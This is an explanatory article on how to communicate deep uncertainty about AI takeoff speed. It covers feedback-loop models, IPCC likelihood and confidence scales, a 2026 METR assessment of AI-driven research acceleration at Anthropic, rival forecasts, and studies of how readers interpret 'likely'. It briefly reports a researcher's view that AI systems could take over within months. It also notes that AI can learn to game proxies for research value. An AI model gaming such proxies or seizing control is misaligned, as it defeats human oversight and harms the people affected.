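# Communicating Deep Uncertainty About AI Takeoff Speed

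## What is AI takeoff speed, and what makes uncertainty about it deep?

AI takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to ability far beyond it. Writers usually call a takeoff that lasts months "fast" and one that lasts years "slow", and some people expect no takeoff at all. Takeoff speed matters for policy because it determines how long governments and companies would have to react once AI systems can do the work of the people who build them.

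Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects that both terms are vague, and much of the difficulty in forecasting takeoff comes from this.

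A timeline forecasts when AI will reach some milestone, while takeoff speed is how fast it advances afterwards. Two forecasters might both expect AI to match human researchers in 2028, but one might expect superintelligence by early 2029 and the other not before 2040. Cotra suspects that differences over takeoff speed now explain most of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is, since many people who worry little about catastrophe have come to accept very short timelines to AGI. She adds that the people with the shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by "AGI", which makes takeoff look longer because it is measured from an earlier point.

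### The feedback loop

The argument for a fast takeoff is that AI could speed up its own improvement. AI companies employ researchers to improve AI. If AI systems can do that research themselves, each improvement adds to the cognitive labour available for producing the next one. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden model this feedback loop with the supply of computing power held fixed, so all the progress in their model comes from better software.

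Skeptics of an "intelligence explosion" often object that it would require better chips, which are slow to design and build. Eth and Davidson reply, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that better software alone could make AI dramatically more capable on existing chips.

Whether the loop then speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. This is measured by the returns to research and development, which *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* defines as r if doubling the research input multiplies the output by 2^r. If AI does all the research, and the input is all the research effort spent so far, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the fifth takes three months when r = 2 and sixteen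 years when r = 0.5. When r = 1, every doubling takes twelve months. These figures are illustrations, not anyone's estimates, but they show how much the outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes the same contest in different terms. In the model, ideas for experiments get harder to find while AI systems get better at "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last. The group's simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power is available.

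### Two ways to measure a takeoff

One way to measure takeoff speed is to pick two capability milestones and count the time between them. The AI Futures Project does this, and two of its milestones have become common reference points. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places roughly at the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group places superintelligence later, at the point where AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

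Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by its effects in the physical world. Her baseline is the average pace of progress over the past twenty years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI takes over all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace would happen in each calendar year after that.

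On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, then needs only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop must also include the physical production of chips and everything else AI runs on, so the world takes some years to become unrecognizable. Cotra thinks most skeptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or merely to maintain its old pace where it would otherwise have stagnated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a similar measure, a century of technological progress in a few years. Other authors measure takeoff speed by economic output.

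The two approaches can give different answers about the same events. On Cotra's fast view, physical technology barely improves while the software loop is running. Someone counting milestones inside an AI company would then see a nearly finished takeoff before any takeoff was visible in batteries or robots.

### Calibration and its limits

Forecasters state such expectations as probabilities, and the standard check on those probabilities is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other percentages. If she gives a 70% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and only 50 happen, she was overconfident.

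Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate takes many events. If she gives 70% to a takeoff shorter than a year, and the takeoff lasts three years, that one miss is consistent with either a good forecast or a bad one. Readers can learn something about her judgment from her record on other questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but the less takeoff resembles those questions, the less they can infer about her takeoff forecast.

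In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as an insurer does. He reserved "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that "it is impossible to form a group of instances". But he thought the difference has no practical effect when someone faces a single decision in isolation, because people turn their opinion into odds and feel toward those odds as they would toward any other probability.

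Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg gave reasons to doubt the concession in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One of his thought experiments uses two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. When people are offered $100 for drawing a red ball, most prefer to draw from the first urn. When they are offered $100 for a black ball instead, most still prefer the first urn.

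No probability can account for both choices. Let p be the chance of drawing red from the second urn. Preferring the first urn when red wins implies that p is below 0.5. Preferring it when black wins implies that 1 − p is below 0.5, so p must be above 0.5. Yet many people stand by their choices after thinking them over. Ellsberg called what troubles them about the second urn ambiguity, meaning that their information is too thin or too conflicting for them to trust any one set of odds. He observed that many people in that position act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest. A minority choose the second urn both times, which breaks the same rules.

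A forecaster could naturally say there is "a 50% chance of red" for either urn, and readers could not tell from that number which urn the forecaster meant.

### Why takeoff counts as deeply uncertain

In their review of sea-level forecasts, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, separate two kinds of uncertainty in much the same way. Quantifiable uncertainty is the spread within a single, well-defined probability distribution. Ambiguity is what no single distribution captures. It arises when reasonable analysts, working from the same facts by different methods, arrive at different distributions and cannot agree how much weight each deserves. (In a 2021 assessment, climate scientists had drawn it as a band around the rival curves, called a p-box.)

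Ambiguity is closely related to deep uncertainty, a term that Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defined for long-range policy analysis at the RAND Corporation. Their definition covers cases in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

- which conceptual models describe the forces that will shape the outcome
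- which probability distributions to use for the key variables and parameters in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The first two describe takeoff well. The third matters much more when people choose a policy than when they state a forecast.

No AI takeoff has happened yet, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a typical length. Earlier inventions, including computers, made researchers more productive, but none took over the whole job of inventing its own successor. The AI Futures Project sees "nothing close to an expert consensus" even on when AGI will arrive, and describes the literature on what follows as younger still. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, calls its model the best one available of automated AI research, but says he trusts it less on takeoff speeds than on timelines, and doesn't trust it very much on timelines.

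Researchers also disagree about how to model takeoff, including whether r is above or below 1 and which quantity to measure. Davidson and Houlden look mainly at trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance, while the AI Futures Project thinks research taste is more useful to track. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes a similar dispute over timelines. It reports that people disagree strongly about how far one widely used trend, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, will bend upward, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

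Even forecasters who use the same model can disagree about takeoff speed. Kokotajlo and a co-author share a model, but he sets the rate at which AI's research taste improves at 3.0 and his co-author sets it at 2.1. According to the AI Futures Project, changing only that value to 2.1 lengthens his estimate of the time between full coding automation and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

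The definitions of the milestones also change. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which the same group published in April 2025 alongside a scenario of rapid AI progress, a SAR had to do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster and with 30 times as many copies. By November 2026, the test was which of two workforces a company would prefer. The November post also describes TED-AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and a system could plausibly pass the first test before the second. The starting point of takeoff varies as well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measure takeoff from full coding automation, which comes before SAR. Differences in wording can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the group cites, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one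 definition and 2116 under another.

A forecaster can always average over the rival models and publish a single distribution, and for some decisions she has to. The result fairly states her own opinion, but it doesn't show that a colleague with the same evidence could weight the models differently. The possibility of such disagreement doesn't mean that nothing is known. Kopp and colleagues observe that "deep uncertainty" sounds like an all-or-nothing condition, while ambiguity comes in degrees, and new data can reduce it.

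### The climate panel's two scales

A forecaster in this position must convey both how probable an outcome is and how good the grounds are for saying so. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a separate scale for each. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out both scales. The IPCC kept the same note for its sixth assessment, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the panel.

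The likelihood scale ties seven phrases to ranges of probability.

| Likelihood phrase | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and the note allows for fuzzy boundaries. It also permits a few extra terms where they help, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%, and warns authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. The IPCC calls this "calibrated language". Here "calibrated" means that the panel has fixed what each phrase stands for, whether or not its forecasts have come true at the stated rates.

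The confidence scale has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence and the degree of agreement. They rate evidence as limited, medium or robust according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula converts the two ratings into a level. Confidence levels are not probabilities, so "high confidence" does not mean an 80% chance or any other figure.

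The IPCC's rules for using the two scales together limit how much authors may claim. If authors can justify a probability for an event, they give a likelihood, and their confidence in it should be high or very high. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they give a confidence level where they can. If the processes behind a quantity are poorly known, they give no confidence level, but report their ratings of evidence and agreement and explain what the outcome depends on. The same applies to any finding with limited evidence and low agreement, which reasonably describes most claims about how long a takeoff would last. Many takeoff forecasts would therefore not qualify for a likelihood phrase.

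### False precision and dismissal

False precision is stating a forecast more exactly than the evidence allows. For example, the invented forecast "Takeoff will last 7.4 months" implies that somebody can tell 7.4 months from 7.5, in a field where two co-authors' choice of one parameter moves the answer by nine months. Forecasters also show false precision when they publish one model's median and leave out models with conflicting results.

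Dismissal is treating a forecast's uncertainty as a reason to ignore what it warns of. Another invented sentence illustrates it: "Experts can't say whether takeoff would last months or decades, so governments have no reason to prepare for it." The premise may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a range from months to decades includes months. The speaker has planned as though a takeoff that short were impossible, without making a forecast to support this. Someone who studies the evidence and concludes that a fast takeoff is improbable isn't dismissing the warning, because they have made a forecast that others can argue with. Mastrandrea and colleagues urged climate authors to report the tails of their distributions because risk depends on the size of the consequences as well as their probability. An unlikely outcome can therefore still deserve preparation.

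## How far apart are current takeoff forecasts, and why?

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of superintelligence within about three years above 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at 10–20%. Patel (2026), who hosted the two on his podcast for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they thought the gap fairly small, since either figure is high enough to call for a serious plan. Their central dates are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A journalist could truthfully describe their forecasts as similar or very different, depending on which pair of numbers she used.

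Much of the argument among forecasters that month was about a single measurement, of how fast one company was improving its models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up research at the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran for eleven weeks, ending in late October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR researchers. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. Lorica (2026) notes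 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that the pace at which Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks had likely about doubled, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the uncertainty high and said it would not be surprised if the current pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, abbreviated this to "CI ~1.3x-3x". "CI" normally means a confidence interval, which comes with a stated percentage, but METR gave none for those figures.

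METR did publish a confidence interval for a narrower quantity, the growth of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied how it analysed the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, almost triple the earlier rate. The confidence interval describes the noise within one analysis, while the wider range comes from choices on which reasonable analysts differ, which is closer to what Kopp and colleagues call ambiguity.

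Including models from all developers brought the factor down to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Only the first explanation would be a reason to distrust the higher figure.

The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress made a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue this if the chart showed only the public models, so outsiders could easily have missed the change.

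AI may not account for all of the acceleration, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips or finding a better training method. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025.

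Readers cannot check the grounds for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The hidden evidence might not settle the matter, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

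Small differences in the speed-up factor matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a dispute over the company's earlier statement that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

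### The AI Futures Project's missed forecast

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that their timelines were slightly shorter but otherwise little changed, and that better modelling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029.

On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published a very different forecast. All of them now thought SAR would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Several kinds of evidence had changed their views, most of all METR's assessment.

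They inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive from their model, had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so such a miss doesn't prove a model wrong, but the group treated it as a failure and began looking for the cause, without reaching strong conclusions.

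How far off the August forecasts were depends on whether METR's estimate is right. If the true acceleration factor were 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, and AI were responsible for 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.24. The forecasts would then look much more accurate. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, although Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in a document released about six weeks before METR reported.

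For the new forecast the group tried six methods.

| Method | Date for SAR | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 | Employees may overestimate; the assumed curve may be too slow |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
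| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much automation there was a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) | Gives later dates if it must also fit an estimate for May 2026 |

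Filtering means running the old model many times with different settings and keeping only the runs in which AI has sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. In those runs, AI systems typically have the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and they then reach SAR quickly through further automation. The group next also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026. That pushed the dates back, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the runs that fit November alone.

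Filtering is a sensible way to use a new observation, but here it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs reached 1.7 by November. If the model's forecast was off because it lacks some mechanism, rather than because its settings were a little low, the remaining runs may match the November result for the wrong reasons and give misleading forecasts for 2027.

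The six methods give fairly similar dates, and five of them put SAR in 2027, but they aren't all independent. Most start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's data about itself, so an error in either would move several of the dates together. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn its main conclusions.

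### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) goes further, arguing that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Her argument has three steps. First, researchers mainly improve software, which is one of two sources of progress. The other is the growing amount of computing power that companies use for training. Suppose each source had earlier supplied one unit of progress a year. If computing power still supplies one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from software, so the rate of software progress must triple. Cotra's own assumptions give a factor of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

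Second, finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) that gives the two equal weight, so if computing power is fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discovery two to three times faster would take four to nine times as much labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Several months of faster progress have used up easy improvements sooner than usual, so keeping up the pace now takes even more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount. Cotra compares this to a bubble in which each researcher gets ten days for every day outside. She calls the estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models.

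The result depends heavily on the exponent. If discovery rose with labour to the power of two thirds instead of one half, the second step would give roughly three to five times as much labour, instead of four to nine. The smaller increase wouldn't necessarily mean a slower takeoff, because labour would also matter more for future progress.

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the researchers who build the next ones. In that case, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR's assessment covers too short a period to establish how strong the compounding is.

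Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project calls it "likely". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, and he thinks a plan that works only if it comes in 2027 is as bad as one that works only if it comes later. He found METR's result less surprising than most did, and thinks people who changed their minds sharply in November should have done so months earlier.

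### Disagreement over parameters

Forecasters can nearly agree about the present and still disagree by years about what follows. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 6 months and each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if f is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1. Ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024 and take 6 × (1 + f + f² + … + f⁹) months.

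| f | Returns to research, r | First two doublings | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 10.2 months | 1.6 years |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 11.4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 months | 5.0 years |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 12.6 months | 8.0 years |

The second column gives the matching value of r, from the formula in the previous section. These values too are only illustrations.

The fastest and slowest cases are less than three months apart after two doublings, but more than six years apart after ten. To tell them apart after about a year, an observer would have to distinguish two doublings in 10.2 months from two in 12.6, a ratio of about 1.2. METR's confidence interval for a year of Anthropic's progress is wider than that, running from 1.5 to 2.8, a ratio of almost 2. Better measurement would help, but for some time the data will fit both a takeoff of under two years and one of eight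 years.

A recent model with more realistic components shows the same sensitivity. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose gains survive at full scale. AI can practise this because the large run soon shows whether the gain was real. The other is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, such as a more useful or more original model. Feedback on that is slow and hard to measure, and AI can learn to game any proxy for it.

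In the baseline version, the first kind of taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures Project's model, but the second improves by only 0.5. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. Raising the second rate to 3 as well moves the arrival twenty months earlier, to June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

There is little evidence yet for choosing between 0.5 and 3. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which AI can improve quickly even if its judgment of hard-to-measure value barely changes. The argument for the lower number, which is about what AI can learn from feedback, is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate.

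### Disagreement over model structure

The doubling example assumes that f stays constant, but forecasters disagree about whether it would, even roughly. Suppose f is 0.7 for the first five doublings, which take about 17 months, and that researchers then run short of computing power for experiments, so that each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Ten doublings would then take 8.8 years instead of 1.6. The two cases are identical for the first 17 months, so even a careful estimate of f during that time would not reveal the difference. A forecaster has to decide beforehand whether her model includes such a bottleneck.

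Erdil and Kokotajlo have a similar disagreement. Erdil accepts that better AI helps with AI research, but he doubts that the feedback loop would run for many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Patel quotes him saying that the evidence is not sufficient for high confidence that it would. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and more likely than not that progress will then accelerate a lot.

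Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once it does. He explains the difference by dividing the feedback loop into stages.

- Better AI supplies more research labour. Recent gains in capability brought large gains in labour, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
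- More labour adds to the total research effort, but only if computing power for experiments doesn't hold it back. Progress has roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in computing power, which rules out the strictest bottleneck theories. A shortage could still bite later.
- More research effort produces better AI. Part of the recent speed-up came from progress simply getting easier, through reinforcement learning for instance, so Davidson now thinks this link a little stronger too.

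Davidson also says that some improvements to algorithms may appear only when companies train larger models, in which case software progress would slow once the supply of chips stopped growing. METR's finding of no foreseeable bottleneck is some evidence against this, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion may or may not happen. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and thinks society couldn't handle that.

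Changing a model's structure doesn't always change its forecast. ronbodkin split research taste into two kinds, and when both improved at the same rate, the date for TED-AI was within about a month of the AI Futures Project's median. The split mattered only because it let one kind improve more slowly than the other. Adding a bottleneck on experiments is a more serious structural change, since it can stop a takeoff that would otherwise have finished within months.

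### Disagreement over what to forecast

Some forecasts appear to disagree because they are about different events. Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the point at which humans drop out of AI research, some effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover. Christiano's figure of six to twelve months is for a possible takeover, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 is for SAR. Readers can't tell from these dates alone whether Christiano expects faster research than the group does or thinks a takeover requires less capable AI.

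In July 2026, before METR's assessment, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that no milestone AI companies could reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) also urges people to take recursive self-improvement seriously. His claim about jobs could hold even if SAR arrived in 2027, because firms and workers might take years to adapt to what the labs produce. Cotra's measure, the pace of physical technology, falls between progress in the lab and its effect on jobs.

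Even when people agree on which ability matters, they can measure it in ways that give different speeds. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them on eight research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The human comparison was the best expert attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 could match it with 2.3 times less experimental computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the best models' advantage has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

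Sherburn also compared the models' final scores and found no break in the trend, with performance still doubling every 14.6 months. This is probably because progress on a task slows over time, so a slightly better researcher ends with a slightly better score but passes the expert's mark much earlier. Although both figures describe the same models on the same tasks, a forecaster who extends the earlier figure will expect research taste to improve nearly five times as fast as one who extends this one.

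## What do readers take "likely" and "very likely" to mean?

When the AI Futures Project announced in November 2026 that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, readers had to judge for themselves how probable "likely" is. Psychologists have run experiments on such judgments for decades. The most useful ones for forecasters test phrases that an institution has defined, so researchers can compare what readers understood with what the authors meant. Most of these experiments use sentences from the IPCC, which defines "likely" as 66–100% and "very likely" as 90–100%. The rest use sentences from intelligence reports, or invented ones like them.

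### Readings of climate sentences

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois, about 60% of them students. The volunteers read thirteen sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" each appeared in three sentences, and one used "more likely than not". For each sentence, they moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors had in mind, then gave the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

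One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, as a careful reader of the report might. The remaining volunteers saw a range of probabilities beside each phrase; some saw the IPCC's own range and others saw a narrower one.

Among volunteers who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading was 86% for "very likely" and 67% for "likely". The median was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the IPCC uses "very unlikely" to mean no more than 10%. Budescu and his co-authors call this pattern regressive, meaning that people read both high and low phrases as closer to 50% than the writers intended.

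People differed widely around these medians. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. Of those who saw no numbers in the sentences, 64% also put at least one pair of phrases in the wrong order, for example by rating "likely" above "very likely". Yet each person's answers were fairly stable from one sentence to the next, so most of the spread seems to come from people giving the same words different meanings. Some of it may be simple mistakes. In *CAPphrase*, a public dataset of how people interpret such phrases, Kucharski (2026) discarded answers very far from a phrase's average because a few respondents may have read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

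The regressive pattern arises partly because the scale stops at 0% and 100%. A reader who places "very likely" too high can miss by only a few points, but one who places it too low can miss by dozens. Variation between readers therefore lowers the average for "very likely" and, in the same way, raises it for "very unlikely". This is a reason to trust medians more than means here, but it can't explain a median of 33% for "very unlikely", since half of the readers gave at least that figure.

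In 2012 the same researchers published a survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans, whose readings were much closer to 50%. The mean was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely", according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) gives means of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely", probably from the same survey. If so, the mean readings of the four phrases spanned only 21 percentage points, while the IPCC's definitions span nearly the whole scale.

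A third study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting on communication, says that people in every sample read the sentences as closer to 50% than the authors intended. The size of the error varies between countries. *Lost in translation?*, a separate comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readings departed further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more.

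The evidence on whether prior beliefs affect how readers interpret these terms is mixed. In the 2012 and 2014 studies, people who believed more strongly in climate change took the IPCC's forecasts of it as more probable. The 2009 volunteers showed no consistent link. *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) also found none in two samples of just under 200 people each. These findings may not conflict, since a weak link that shows up among thousands of people could easily be missed among 200. They do suggest that readers' opinions explain only a small part of their differences over "likely".

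### Printing the number in the sentence

In the combined format, the author prints the range beside the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This helped in all three studies. Among the Illinois volunteers, it cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. The median for "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still well above the IPCC's limit of 10%.

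The 2014 study compared people who could look up the definitions in a table with people who saw the combined format, and it shows which phrases gained most.

| Phrase | Estimates in the IPCC's range, table only | Estimates in the IPCC's range, combined format |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

Agreement on the two extreme phrases roughly doubled, but nearly two thirds of the estimates for "very likely" were still below 90% when the sentence gave 90% as the minimum.

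The overlapping ranges in the IPCC's scale can't explain why these estimates missed, though critics often blame them. The overlap leaves some readers unsure whether "likely" runs from 66% to 100% or stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, but anyone who takes it to mean 66–90% will still choose a number inside the IPCC's range. Some people may have skipped the number, and others may have answered with their own opinion of the climate rather than what they thought the authors meant. The format of the range matters too. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readings were less regressive when the sentence gave both ends of the range, such as "0–33%", than when it gave only "<33%".

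Wintle and colleagues then tested whether the combined format works outside climate science. They gave 924 people, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. The US intelligence community has its own scale with ranges that don't overlap, where "likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. One group saw the phrases alone, one could click through to the table of definitions, one could hover over a phrase to see its range, and one saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

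The researchers scored each person by how far their range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" (officially 5–20%) to mean 1–15%, the two ranges share ten points, from 5 to 15, and together span nineteen, from 1 to 20, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% for phrases alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the mouse and 66% with brackets.

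Like the climate readers, readers in this study took the most extreme phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the official definitions. They did not do this with "likely", which they put at 73% on average, somewhat above the 67.5% midpoint of the official range. Whether people's estimates for a phrase are too high or too low depends partly on where the institution sets its range. Budescu has proposed moving the IPCC's boundaries to match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues set new boundaries using American answers and tested them on the British and Australian data, about 40% of estimates fell inside the ranges, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. That gain is about as large as the average gain from the combined format in 2014.

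### Why a table of definitions does little

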